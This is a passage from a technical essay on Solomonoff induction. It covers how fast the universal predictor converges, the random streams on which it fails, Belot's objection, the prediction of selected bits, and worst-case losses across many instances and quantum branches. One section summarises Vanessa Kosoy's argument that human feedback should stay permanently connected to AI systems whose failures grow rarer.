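where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program for the source when x is available as input. In his example, a source repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits. The bound for the entire stream allows for something like a million errors. After one image, the new bound allows only a few, because a program can now copy the image from the data.

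More zeros don't help in this way for the switching source, because a program for it must still specify when the ones begin. The predictor also can't compute the bound, because the bound depends on μ, which the predictor is still learning.

### What "fast" means

The literature on Solomonoff induction calls its convergence both very fast and very slow, sometimes within one paper, because the two descriptions refer to different things. Leike and Hutter write that it produces reliable predictions "extremely fast", and a few pages later that its belief in a true universal rule converges more slowly than any computable function would.

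Convergence can be fast in three senses. Hutter calls it "rapid" when the squared errors have a finite sum, so that few steps have errors above any given size. In the second sense, the error is small at most steps. Rathmanner and Hutter note that on a deterministic stream, M's error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. In the third and strictest sense, the error stays below a given threshold forever after a known step. M is fast in the first two senses but not the third. Other predictors can be fast in the third sense without having a finite total error, as a comparison on endless zeros shows.

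| Predictor | Probability of a 1 after n zeros | Sum of the errors | When the error falls below 1% for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule of succession | 1/(n + 2) | infinite | after 99 zeros |
| Half the weight on endless zeros, half on Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2)² | about 0.64 | after 9 zeros |
| M | about 2^−K(n) | finite | at some step, but no program can find such a step for every threshold |

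The half-and-half mixture in the middle row, a version of one that Hutter discusses, looks best on every count, but it does much worse than M on some other streams. If the zeros stop after 2^1024 steps, the mixture gives the 1 a probability of about 2^−2048 and loses 2,048 bits. M loses about 21 bits plus a constant, since a program for 2^1024 only has to specify the exponent. The mixture's errors on endless zeros are guaranteed to stop early because it gives almost no weight to sources that switch at a simple but distant time, whereas a predictor that dominates every computable source has to keep some weight on all of them.

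If the source makes independent draws with a fixed probability, ignoring switches is harmless. Hutter states that for a mixture restricted to such sources, the expected squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true probabilities at step n is at most about K/n, where K is the complexity of the true probability. This bound gives a step by which the expected error falls below any chosen level, up to a constant factor. He thinks the assumption of such a source is fair for dice and balls from an urn, but more than questionable for sunrises.

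Knowing that the total error is finite is enough for someone who makes many small bets and can absorb an occasional loss, but someone who wants to stop checking a predictor needs to know when the errors will stop. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, which studies a related method that predicts with a single well-chosen hypothesis, acknowledges that cumulative error may be the wrong measure of convergence speed.

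### Rarer and rarer failures

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks this slowness affects any learner that prefers simple explanations, not only M. She sees no other reasonable way to learn, so she regards the all-zeros stream as an example of how learners generally behave. A learner with this preference extends the pattern it has seen until the data cross some natural boundary where a different rule applies. It fails there, learns the new rule, and predicts well until the next boundary. Each stretch of good predictions tends to be longer than the last.

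She worries that researchers who improve an AI system by trial and error would see failures become rare and conclude that it had become robust, when robustness was growing very slowly. During one of the long stretches without failures, the system might go from below human ability to far above it, and the next failure could then be fatal. So she argues that any method of keeping an AI system aligned must leave its sources of correction, such as human feedback, permanently connected. Researchers could in principle disconnect them once the system had learned everything it could from them, but it would be very hard to know when that had happened.

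The earlier calculation supports her view that the evidence is weak. If going from n quiet steps to 2^n reduces the doubt by no more than a constant factor, then a record of a billion successes (about 2^30) is hardly better evidence against a late switch than a record of thirty. This conclusion depends on the probabilities M assigns, though, and someone who considers late switches less likely will find the record more reassuring.

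The all-zeros stream doesn't by itself show that failures will occur, because nothing goes wrong on it and M's only error is excessive caution. The failures in Kosoy's account correspond to the source that switches, so her argument also assumes that the world contains boundaries the learner hasn't met. That assumption seems reasonable for a system whose abilities and surroundings keep changing, but much less so for one that does the same narrow task on the same kind of data.

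Hutter's bound on future errors also depends on what happened during the quiet stretch. In the mathematical example, every step is another zero, and zeros carry no information about the switch. Real data can be more informative. If a system has already worked in many different settings, the shortest description of the remaining rules, given that experience, may be quite short, which lowers the bound. So a tester learns more by deliberately taking the system across boundaries between settings than by waiting, but still has to think of the right boundaries.

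### Learners that can be computed

No one can run M, so it matters whether learners that people can run also converge slowly. Kosoy expects them to converge faster than M, at a rate set by a resource-limited version of the busy beaver function, but still very slowly.

Making a predictor computable doesn't by itself tell us when its errors stop. One example is a mixture with a candidate source for each program p. The source runs p in the background, one step per bit, and emits zeros until p halts and ones from then on. It has a weight of 2^−length(p), and any leftover weight goes on endless zeros. A program can calculate this mixture's predictions exactly, because the chance that the first 1 comes at step n depends only on which programs halt at step n, and running the short enough programs for n steps shows which ones do.

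If this learner receives endless zeros, the probability it assigns to a 1 ever appearing depends on the total weight of the programs that will halt later. That weight shrinks to zero, but no faster than in M's case. Andreev proves that if a series has computable terms and its sum is random in the technical sense, its remainder shrinks at a busy beaver rate. The total weight of all halting programs is such a sum. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) proves a converse, that any computable series converging this slowly has a random sum.

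Limiting the computing time per prediction doesn't help either. The candidates can test programs at a fixed, slow pace and switch to 1s when the test shows that p has halted. The total weight is the same as before, so Andreev's theorem still applies.

A computable learner does have a computable date if the total probability it gives to a 1 ever appearing can be computed in advance to any precision. Subtracting the part that the data have already ruled out leaves the part still assigned to a 1 appearing later. The half-and-half mixture meets this condition because it initially gives endless zeros a probability of exactly 1/2.

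Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, find a similar division for Bayesian learners with computable priors in general. If the learner estimates a quantity whose average it can compute, the estimate converges at a computable rate on some random data streams. They leave open whether it does so on the other random streams, which make up almost all streams under a fair coin. For a broader class of quantities, they construct cases where, on every suitably random stream, the estimate of at least one quantity has no computable rate of convergence. Their proof encodes the halting problem in that quantity.

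A limit on memory does impose a deadline. A deterministic learner with s bits of memory has at most 2^s internal states, so on endless zeros it must return to an earlier state within 2^s steps, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. Any kind of error that ever stops does so within those 2^s steps. That is about 10^30 steps for a learner with 100 bits of memory. For a learner with a kilobyte, the number of steps has more than 2,400 digits.

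## On which data does it never become correct?

Solomonoff's theorem allows M to fail forever on a set of streams to which the true source gives probability zero, but it doesn't describe those streams. M fails on an endless run of zeros from a fair coin, for example, though it's hard to count that failure against the method because the data look nothing like coin tosses.

M also fails to converge on some streams that look like normal output of the source, though textbooks claimed for a while that it converges on all of them. Explaining why requires a precise definition of a stream that looks random.

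### Streams that look random

Per Martin-Löf gave the standard definition of a random stream in 1966. A stream is Martin-Löf random for a source μ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, such as a check on the long-run frequency of ones. In 1973 Levin found an equivalent definition, under which a stream is random if the ratio M(x)/μ(x) never exceeds some fixed number as the data x grow longer. The randomness deficiency is log2 of the ratio's largest value, so a stream is random exactly when its deficiency is finite.

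The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most 1 unit and bets against μ at μ's odds. On endless zeros, M's weight for n zeros never falls below some positive constant, while the coin's is 2^−n, so the gambler's money grows without limit and the stream is not random for the coin. If the coin is the source, the odds are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000. The deficiency is therefore finite with probability 1, but the largest deficiency among many instances can be considerable. The choice of universal computer doesn't affect which streams are random, because any two versions of M differ by at most a constant factor.

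Dominance keeps the ratio from falling below w, so on a random stream it stays between two positive bounds. Each step multiplies the ratio by M's probability for the bit that occurred, divided by μ's. If the ratio converges, this factor approaches 1, so M's predictions for those bits become correct. But staying between two bounds does not guarantee that the ratio converges.

A mixture of two coins shows how this can happen. One coin gives a 1 with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, the two have equal weights, and the data are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Each pair of bits is equally likely under both coins, so the mixture never settles on either. Its probability for a 1 alternates between 1/2 and 3/8 and never approaches 1/4 or 3/4, while the ratio of the probability it gives the data so far to the probability the first coin gives them alternates between 1 and 2/3. Hutter and Muchnik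 mention an earlier result that mixtures of coins can fail in this way if there are gaps between the biases, but not if the biases are dense. M would quickly learn to predict the alternating pattern, so a sequence on which M never becomes correct has to be subtler.

### A random stream on which M fails

In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, Hutter (2003) asked whether the textbook claim was true, because the published proof contained an error. A year later, he and Muchnik answered that it is false for some versions of M.

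Their example uses a fair coin as the true source and defines a stream α one bit at a time. Bit n is 0 if M gives the string so far, extended by a 0, a weight of at most 2^−n. Otherwise it is 1. M therefore never gives the first n bits of α a weight above 2^−n. If bit n is 0, this is true by definition. If bit n is 1, the string before it had a weight of at most 2^−(n−1), and more than 2^−n of that went to the 0, which leaves less than 2^−n for the 1. The coin gives the same n bits a probability of 2^−n, so the ratio of M's weight to the coin's probability never exceeds 1, and α is random.

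No program can compute α, but a program can approach it from below by carrying out the same construction with estimates of M that rise over time. As an estimate rises, a bit that was 0 may turn into 1, which may change the bits after it. Read as binary fractions between 0 and 1, the approximations can only increase.

Because of this, one of M's candidates, ν, contains some information about α. It gives the same weight as the coin to the numbers below α, and no weight to the numbers above it. A program can estimate ν from below, because ν only gains weight as the approximations to α increase. Whenever the next bit of α is 0, a 1 would take the stream above α, so ν gives the 0 probability 1. Whenever the next bit is 1, ν gives it a probability below 1/2. So ν predicts the zeros better than the coin does and the ones worse, and the data never eliminate it.

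Hutter and Muchnik then define a new predictor,

M′(x) = 8/9 · ν(x) + 1/9 · M(x).

M′ is universal because it contains M and therefore dominates everything that M dominates. Wherever α continues with 01, ν still has at least a quarter of the coin's weight, and a short calculation shows that M′ gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. In a random stream this happens at about a quarter of all steps. M′ is off by at least 1/6 at each of them, so the sum of its squared errors is infinite.

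Hutter and Muchnik have a second proof that doesn't rely on a large share like the one given to ν. In it, a similar candidate gets as small a share as one likes. The proof shows that either M or the new mixture fails to converge on α, but not which one.

### How common and how narrow the failures are

No choice of weights or universal computer avoids the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture fails on some stream that is random for the fair coin.

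They first show that, at every step where α has a 0, the original M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 by at least some fixed amount. The shortfall is M's probability that the stream will break off. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 would remove this failure, so they also prove a harder theorem about the bits that actually occur. If M's probabilities for those bits converged to 1/2 on α, one could reconstruct α from two other sequences that, at infinitely many lengths n, take fewer than n bits to describe. Nobody can compress a random stream in this way, so M's probabilities don't converge to 1/2.

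Their journal version, *On Martin-Löf (non-)convergence of Solomonoff's universal mixture* (2015), shows that steps with errors above some fixed size keep making up more than a fixed share of all steps so far, and that the same holds for rescaled mixtures. It is still open whether some universal predictor that can't be written as a mixture would do better. Leike notes that the exceptions also affect merging, so M's forecasts of the entire future can fail on random streams too.

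These theorems are about the fair coin. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, extends them to any computable source whose probability for the next bit always lies between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed ε above zero. The construction is nearly the same, but it compares M's weight with the source's instead of with 2^−n. For each such source, some universal predictor fails on some random stream, and every universal mixture fails if the missing probability counts as an error. Saarinen leaves open whether every mixture also fails on the bits that occur. Some restriction on the sources is necessary, because a deterministic source has only one possible stream, and M converges on it.

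The failures are also confined to a narrow class of streams. A machine that had the answers to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, could compute α. A stream is called 2-random if it passes every randomness test even when the tester has those answers, which α does not. A fair coin produces a 2-random stream with probability 1, and Lattimore and Hutter report a proof by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal predictor converges on all such streams. Nobody has settled what happens under definitions of randomness between Martin-Löf randomness and 2-randomness.

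Saarinen calls the failing streams adversarial, because their definition refers to M's own predictions, and suggests that they may not matter in tasks where nobody is trying to fool the learner. The case for ignoring them is stronger than that, since even someone trying to fool M couldn't produce α without solving the halting problem. α isn't computable, so every computable source gives it probability zero, and it is no practical reason to distrust M. But because of α, the guarantee's "with probability 1" can't be replaced with "on all data that look random to every program". Nor does convergence imply randomness, since Lattimore and Hutter also found a stream that isn't random for the coin but on which every universal predictor converges to 1/2.

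### Predictors that converge on every random stream

Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a predictor, W, that converges on every random stream of every computable source. It is a mixture like M, but each candidate must either be a proper probability measure or give zero weight to all strings beyond some length. The candidate ν that spoils M′ meets neither condition. Its total weight is α, read as a number, which is less than 1. W therefore replaces ν with a version that gives zero weight to long strings, so it can no longer disturb the predictions there.

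In exchange, W has a much worse bound on its total error. The candidates are numbered, and the proof needs weights that shrink exponentially with k, so candidate k gets a weight of roughly 2^−k. A source with a 100-bit program could be at around number 2^100. For such a source, the bound on the expected sum of the squared Hellinger distance is about 69 for M but would be about 10^30 for W. W also fails to dominate some of the candidates that M dominates, and Hutter and Muchnik couldn't establish any speed of convergence for W on individual random streams. Giving up a bound of 69 to fix failures that have probability zero doesn't seem worthwhile.

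### Whose probability is zero?

In Solomonoff's theorem, the exceptions have probability zero under the true source. A stream that has probability zero under one source can be certain under another.

A stream can be built, as in Putnam's diagonal argument, by always choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. M gives the first n bits a weight of at most 2^−n, so the stream is random for a fair coin, and Hutter and Muchnik mention it as an alternative definition of α. A fair coin produces this particular stream with probability zero. But a source that always emits it gives it probability 1, and M is wrong by at least 1/2 at every step. The theorem doesn't cover this source, because it isn't computable. So the exceptions are negligible only if the source is computable.

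Sterkenburg observed that two universal predictors can disagree for ever, which is easy to verify on the original α. Suppose one predictor puts 99% of its weight on ν and 1% on M, and the other puts 99% on the fair coin and 1% on M. Both are universal, and both converge with probability 1 under every computable source. Yet wherever α continues with 01, the first gives the 0 a probability of at least 0.96, while the second always stays between 0.49 and 0.51. If α did arrive, the initial choice of weights would keep affecting the predictions, however much data came in.

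### Belot's objection

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) objects more generally to theorems of this kind. A theorem that Paul Lévy published in 1937 implies that a Bayesian agent's probability for a hypothesis about an endless stream of bits converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of streams to which the agent's prior gives probability zero. *Convergence to the Truth* calls this the failure set. The agent must therefore be certain in advance that it will converge to the truth, even if the failure set is large by some other standard. Belot concludes that the theorems make "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

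The other standard comes from topology and can be described with a game. Two players take turns extending a string of bits, each adding any finite number of bits per turn. A set of streams is topologically typical if the second player can make the resulting infinite stream fall inside it, whatever the first player does.

One of Belot's examples is whether the stream is the binary expansion of a rational number, meaning that it eventually repeats the same block for ever. Suppose the agent uses the rescaled M. On one turn, the second player adds zeros until M's probability that the stream will eventually repeat is above 90%. On the next, the player adds irregular bits until the probability is below 10%, and then goes back to zeros. Both moves are always possible because, for any string so far, "this string, then zeros" and "this string, then coin tosses" are computable sources, and M merges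 with each of them. The probability therefore keeps rising above 90% and falling below 10% for ever on a topologically typical set of streams.

The same game shows that M's predictions converge to the fair coin's only on an atypical set of streams. The second player only has to add enough zeros on every turn that M assigns a probability near 1 to another zero. Yet this atypical set has probability 1 under the coin.

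But topologically typical streams are a poor model of data. The second player can also make the frequency of ones swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, by adding enough zeros on one turn and enough ones on the next, so the law of large numbers fails on a topologically typical stream. If failing on such streams were a reason to reject M, it would also be a reason to stop expecting a fair coin to land heads about half the time.

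The two standards don't always conflict. *Pride and Probability* classifies the questions an agent might ask by their logical complexity, to determine when convergence is typical in both senses. "Will a 1 ever appear?" is an easy question. M converges to the truth on every stream, because the first 1 settles it, and on endless zeros M's probability that no 1 will appear tends to 1. Whether the stream eventually repeats is a harder question, because no finite amount of data settles it either way.

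Another response is to make agents more modest. Lévy's theorem assumes that probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. An agent who drops this assumption can doubt that its opinions will converge. Some philosophers have proposed "modest" credences in reply to Belot, but *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) shows that agents with these credences can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, which seems worse than the arrogance they were meant to avoid.

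Belot's charge applies to an agent that adopts M as its own beliefs, but not to Solomonoff's theorem. The theorem is conditional: if a given computable source generates the data, failure has probability zero under that source. Someone can accept this without any confidence that the condition holds, but an agent that adopts M can't doubt that the source is computable. For example, M can give positive probability to only countably many frequencies of heads, so for most values of a coin's bias it gives probability zero to the frequency that will occur. Belot is right to object, because the agent would be certain of something nobody has shown.

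### When only some of the bits follow a rule

The exceptions so far have been single streams that no computable source would produce with positive probability. Data that only partly follow a rule are a more ordinary problem. In the earlier stream, for example, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. Solomonoff's theorem applies if a fair coin supplies the other bits, because the whole source is then computable. It doesn't cover the stream if those bits come from an uncomputable process, even though the repeats are still easy to predict.

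Suppose a program can look at the data so far and always either name the next bit correctly or decline to predict. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved that the rescaled M learns to predict the bits that the program names, on every such stream without exception.

To see why, suppose that the data so far are x and that the pattern fixes the next bit. Some programs print x and then the wrong bit. Since the pattern is computable, we can modify each of these programs to halt at its first violation of the pattern. The wrong bit's weight therefore comes from programs that can be made to print one exact string and stop, and the total weight of such programs is 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor. The right bit also gets weight from programs that keep printing, which have an advantage because they don't need to specify where x ends. This advantage grows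 without limit on every stream, so M's probability for the wrong bit shrinks to zero.

The last step of this proof relies on an unpublished theorem by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky. Bauwens and Kuznetsov looked for a public proof of the theorem and didn't find one. Their bound on the squared errors, from October 2026, gives a separate proof of convergence, since the errors must go to zero if the sum of their squares is finite.

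That bound and their result that the sum of the unsquared errors can exceed any fixed limit come from a game. Alice places weights on strings, with a total of at most 1. Each weight stands for probability that M might give to a violation of the pattern right after that string. Bob divides one unit of probability among the branching streams. Both can add to what they have placed but never take anything back, because a program can only estimate M from below. Alice's score along a stream is the sum of the ratios of her weight to Bob's probability at each string along it.

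If Bob knew all of Alice's weights in advance, he could hold her score to 1 by placing his probability where the weights are. But Alice can wait until he has committed his probability and then add weight where he has placed little. This lets her reach a score of order log N on some stream of N bits.

However, Bob has a strategy that limits how often the ratio is large, with fewer than i(i + 1)2^i strings along any stream having a ratio above 2^−i. A ratio between 2^−i and twice that has a square of at most 4 · 4^−i, so the squares of all ratios up to 1 add up to at most 32. Without squaring, the bound for each i is about 2i(i + 1), and these bounds add up to infinity.

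Translating Alice's strategy back into M's errors gives a sum that grows even more slowly, at the rate of log N/(log log N)² given earlier. Ignoring an unknown constant, this is about 1.2 after a billion bits and reaches 10 only after about 2^1000 bits. Someone who always guesses the bit to which M assigns the higher probability makes only finitely many mistakes on the pattern, since each mistake adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squares.

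In online classification, a learner predicts the label of each input and then finds out the correct one, as in the earlier example of black-and-white and colour films. For labelling rules with a k-bit program and a fixed time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov replace the exponential bound with a polynomial one by grouping the rules. At each label, they follow the answer that most of the remaining rules give and set aside the rules that disagree for the next group. A rule can be in the minority only about k times, because the set of rules remaining with it shrinks by at least half each time. So about k groups cover all 2^k rules.

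| What a k-bit program determines | Sum of the errors on those bits | Sum of the squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stream | at most k ln 2, plus a constant | at most k ln 2, plus a constant |
| Some of the bits | can exceed any limit | at most of order k⁴ · 2^(2k) |
| Labels, with a time limit on the rule | can exceed any limit | at most of order k³ · (log k)⁴ |
| Labels, if the predictor doesn't have to predict the inputs | at most k ln 2, plus a constant | at most k ln 2, plus a constant |

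Increasing the program's length from 10 bits to 20 multiplies the bound for classification by about 23 and the bound for general patterns by about 17 million.

Even for the rule that labels every input 0, the sum of the errors can exceed any limit if the inputs are chosen badly. The rule is simple, so the difficulty must come from the inputs. M has to predict them as well as the labels, and programs that describe the inputs take up some of its weight. The last row of the table is for a variant of M that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to labels. Because this variant doesn't predict inputs, the short proof for deterministic sources works again, and the total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant on every sequence of inputs.

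## How wrong is the worst-predicted of many instances?

The bounds so far apply to one instance at a time. Simple arithmetic shows that when many instances run on different data, at least one predicts badly, whatever predictor they use.

### A loss that no predictor avoids

Suppose N instances of one predictor receive N different histories, all n bits long. A predictor's probabilities for all n-bit strings add up to at most 1, so at least one of the N histories gets a probability of 1/N or less. The instance with that history has a total log loss of at least log2 N bits, or about 20 bits for a million instances. This holds for every predictor, computable or not, because the proof uses no property specific to M.

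The average loss can't be below log2 N either. If a predictor gives each of the N histories a probability of 1/N, every instance loses log2 N bits. If it gives some histories a higher probability, those instances lose a few bits less, but the others' losses increase by more in total.

Guessing has the same problem. If 2^20 instances each receive a different string of 20 bits, and a fixed rule guesses each next bit from the bits so far, exactly one instance receives the opposite of its guess all 20 times.

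The argument assumes that the predictor has no information that distinguishes the instances. A predictor that had a list of the histories and its own place in the list could predict perfectly. But specifying that place takes about log2 N bits, so the bits saved in prediction are added to the instructions.

If each history comes from a deterministic source, the whole loss is due to the predictor's errors, because predicting with the true source would give zero loss. With random sources, some of the loss is unavoidable. Someone who knows that a million coins are all fair loses 20 bits on 20 tosses of each coin, even though they assign the right probabilities every time.

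A predictor that isn't told a coin is fair has to allow for other possibilities, such as a coin with two heads. After 20 heads, the data are the same for both coins, so the predictor must give the same probability of another head. The right answers are 1/2 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin, so it must be off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. If it quickly assigns a high probability to heads on a two-headed coin, it will do badly on a fair coin that happens to start with 20 heads.

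### Twenty heads in a row

Suppose 2^20 instances, about 1.05 million, each watch a separate fair coin. Each instance has a 2^−20 chance of seeing heads on all of its first 20 flips, so on average one of them does. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 2^−20)^(2^20), or about 63%.

Suppose the predictor has only two candidates, "fair coin" and "always heads", and "always heads" takes 5 more bits to describe. "Always heads" then starts with 1/32 of the weight of "fair coin", and each head doubles the odds in its favour. If a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row, the odds for "always heads" over "fair coin" reach 2^15, or 32,768 to 1. The weight left on "fair coin" is split equally between heads and tails, so the predictor's odds for heads on the next toss are about 65,537 to 1, when the true odds are even.

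The instance recovers at the first tail, which takes two more tosses on average. The tail rules out "always heads", and the instance predicts exactly 1/2 from then on. It loses 16 bits on that toss, but it had lost only 5 bits on the run of heads, on which the true source lost 20. Its total loss is then 0.04 bits above that of the true source, the same as for every other instance that has seen a tail, so the total log loss alone would not reveal the bad prediction.

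With more candidates, the error is smaller but lasts longer. One such candidate is a coin of unknown bias, which predicts by Laplace's rule and whose description is also 5 bits longer than the fair coin's. With it included, the instance gives tails a probability of about 1 in 480 after 20 heads, so its loss on the first tail is only about 9 bits. But the tail doesn't rule out the biased coin, which is now 142 times as probable as the fair coin, and the instance gives another head a probability of 91%. If heads and tails then come up equally often, the two coins become equally probable after about 15 more tosses.

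### How far the data can mislead

The ratio M(x)/μ(x), which measures the evidence against the true source μ, can grow large by luck. But if μ generates the data, the probability that the ratio ever reaches R is at most 1/R. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, and it generalizes the earlier limit on the gambler's winnings.

The proof uses the strings at which the ratio first reaches R. None of them is the beginning of another, so M's weights for them add up to at most 1. For each of these strings, μ's probability is at most 1/R of M's weight, so μ's probabilities add up to at most 1/R.

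The evidence for "always heads" over a fair coin attains this limit, because it reaches 2^20 only after 20 heads, which has a probability of exactly 2^−20. Usually the probability of reaching R is below the limit, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gap. Part of the gap comes from the ratio jumping past R instead of landing on it. Another part comes from expected decreases in the ratio along the way, which occur for M without rescaling because of its missing probability. The rest comes from the value the ratio still has on streams where it never reaches R.

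Dominance guarantees some of this last kind of slack, because it keeps the ratio from falling below w. De la Peña and colleagues show that if a ratio starts at 1 and never falls below w, its chance of reaching R is at most (1 − w)/(R − w). For example, a mixture with half its weight on a fair coin and half on "always heads" has a ratio of 2.5 after two heads, which a fair coin produces a quarter of the time. Ville's inequality gives a bound of 2/5, while the sharper formula gives exactly 1/4. For a source with a weight of 2^−100, the difference between the two bounds is negligible.

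The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). So if each instance reaches R with probability at most 1/R, as Ville's inequality guarantees, the chance that any of N instances does is at most N/R. With a million instances, there is at least a 99% chance that the evidence against the truth never reaches 100 million to 1, or about 27 bits, in any of them. The worst case grows by one bit each time the number of instances doubles. The coin example shows that this rate can't be improved, because about one instance in N starts with log2 N heads.

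### How M recovers from bad luck

Recovery is harder to analyse for M than for the small mixtures, since M has infinitely many candidates whose weight a lucky run can raise. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) warn in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that M can predict very badly after a past that is untypical of the true source. Such pasts are rare and contribute little to the average error, so a small average doesn't rule out large errors in an instance that has had one.

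Suppose an instance has data x with d bits of evidence against the truth, so that M(x)/μ(x) is 2^d. By dominance, its future log loss can exceed the true source's by at most K(μ) + d bits. After 1,000 heads from a fair coin, d is about 1,000, so this allows a very large loss. Chernov and colleagues prove a much smaller limit,

K(μ) + K(d), plus a constant,

with d rounded up to a whole number. K(1,000) is at most about 20 bits.

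The proof uses Ville's inequality, which implies that the streams on which the evidence against μ exceeds d bits have a total probability of at most 2^−d under μ. A candidate can therefore multiply μ's probabilities on those streams by 2^d without the total exceeding 1. A program needs only μ and d to describe this candidate. In the coin example, it resembles the hypothesis "1,000 heads, then fair tosses". The run of heads is evidence for that hypothesis, so M can give it high weight without 1,000 bits of new evidence for the fair coin.

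This, combined with the union bound, limits the future loss of the worst-predicted of N instances. Since d is at most log2 N plus a few bits for nearly every group of N instances, K(d) is at most about 2 log2 log2 N. That is about 9 bits for a million instances and about 11 for a trillion. The constant doesn't depend on N, but nobody knows its size for a realistic choice of universal computer.

### The total error of the worst instance

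Hutter and Muchnik proved that on a single stream, the sum of the squared Hellinger distance h exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). With N instances, a union bound raises this probability to at most N · e^(−c/2). Setting that equal to δ and solving for c shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every instance has a total below

ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ) + 2 ln N.

So a larger number of instances adds only 2 ln N to the bound.

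For the earlier source with a 100-bit program, the table gives limits on the number of steps at which h is at least 0.01. For a fair coin, h is that large when the predictor gives one side a probability of about 0.6 or more. The limits hold for all the instances at once with 99% confidence.

| Number of instances | Limit on the evidence against the truth, in bits | Limit on the steps with h of at least 0.01 |
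|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 7,900 |
| 1,000 | 16.6 | 9,200 |
| 1 million | 26.6 | 10,600 |
| 1 billion | 36.5 | 12,000 |
| 1 trillion | 46.5 | 13,400 |

The worst total does grow with ln N when N instances watch fair coins. One of them typically starts with about log2 N heads, and its h approaches 0.59 per step during that run, so its total is about 0.85 ln N. For some other sources the growth is faster. Hutter and Muchnik note that the ½ in the exponent of their bound can't be raised for M, which implies that for any multiple of ln N smaller than 2, the worst total for some computable source eventually exceeds it.

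These limits apply to totals over an endless stream, so an instance can still be as wrong as any prediction can be at a particular step. In the majority of steps, though, few instances can be badly wrong. For the 100-bit source, the expected number of steps with h of at least 0.01 is at most about 6,900 per instance, so the expected total for a million instances is at most about 6.9 billion. Averaged over the first billion steps, that is at most about seven instances per step. Over the first trillion, the average is below 0.01. Many instances could still go wrong together at a late step, as they would if their common source switched to a new rule then.

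### Infinitely many instances

If there are finitely many instances, then with probability 1 the predictions for all of them eventually stay within 0.01 of the truth, but nobody can say in advance at which step this will start.

With a countable infinity of instances, all still converge with probability 1, because countably many events of probability zero have a total probability of zero. But there need not be a step after which they are all close to the truth. If each instance predicts its own fair coin, then at step t infinitely many of them have had only heads, because each has the same positive chance of this. The largest error at each step never shrinks, though the instances with that error keep changing.

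The bound on total error does survive in a weaker form. Instead of dividing the allowed failure probability δ equally, give instance number i a share of δ/(i(i + 1)). The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every instance i has a total below

ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(i(i + 1)).

With the 100-bit source, this allows about 13,400 steps with h of at least 0.01 for instance number one million, compared with 10,600 for a group of exactly a million. Later instances get weaker guarantees, and the numbering must be fixed before the data arrive.

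In an uncountable population, unlike a countable one, an event that has probability zero for each instance can still be certain to happen to some instance. Suppose a world splits in two at every coin toss, with heads in one branch and tails in the other. After n tosses there are 2^n branches, and exactly one contains only heads. If the tosses never end, every infinite sequence has its own branch, including the sequence of endless heads, where M never converges to 1/2.

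### Branches and their weights

The Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics describes such a world. When someone measures a quantum system, every possible outcome occurs in some branch, and each branch has a weight that takes the place of its probability. Saunders (2021) explains in *The Everett Interpretation* that the total weight of the branches with misleading statistics shrinks exponentially with the number of measurements, but these branches still exist. The people in them, whom he calls "epistemically unlucky", will conclude that quantum mechanics is false.

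If "probability" is read as "branch weight", Solomonoff's theorem implies that M converges in all branches except a set with a total weight of zero. But if every branch counts equally, M can fail in nearly all of them. Suppose that heads has a weight of 0.9 and tails 0.1 at each measurement. After 100 measurements, the branches with at least 80 heads have more than 99.9% of the weight, but they are fewer than one in a billion of the branches. Nearly all branches have about as many heads as tails, and in those M learns to predict heads with probability 1/2 instead of 0.9.

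Saunders rejects calculating probabilities by counting branches. Suppose someone measures a particle's spin, then makes a second measurement only in the branch where the first result was "up". That branch splits in two, so the share of branches in which the first result was "up" rises from a half to two-thirds. The probability of a past result would then depend on what the experimenter did later. A modified rule avoids this by dividing the probability equally at each split, but he objects that physical processes don't produce a definite number of branches to count.

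*One world versus many* (2009) raises the opposite objection. Many observers in a branching world will see convincing evidence against the true statistics, and the paper argues that the theory has no ordinary notion of probability under which any given observer will probably see the right ones. Saunders answers that a large enough ordinary universe also contains people with misleading data, such as someone struck by lightning several times, who may find it hard to believe that no one is behind it.

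The comparison is sound but limited. In an ordinary large universe, the share of observers with misleading data almost certainly matches the probability of getting such data, but in a branching world with unequal weights the two differ. Caring about weight therefore needs a separate justification, and Saunders relies on arguments from decision theory for it. Solomonoff's theorem can't provide that justification because the measure is one of its assumptions.

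### Instances in different worlds

So far, all the instances have had sources of the same complexity. If the sources differ, complexity matters more than the number of instances. The weights 2^−K of N different sources add up to at most 1, so at least one source has a complexity of log2 N bits or more.

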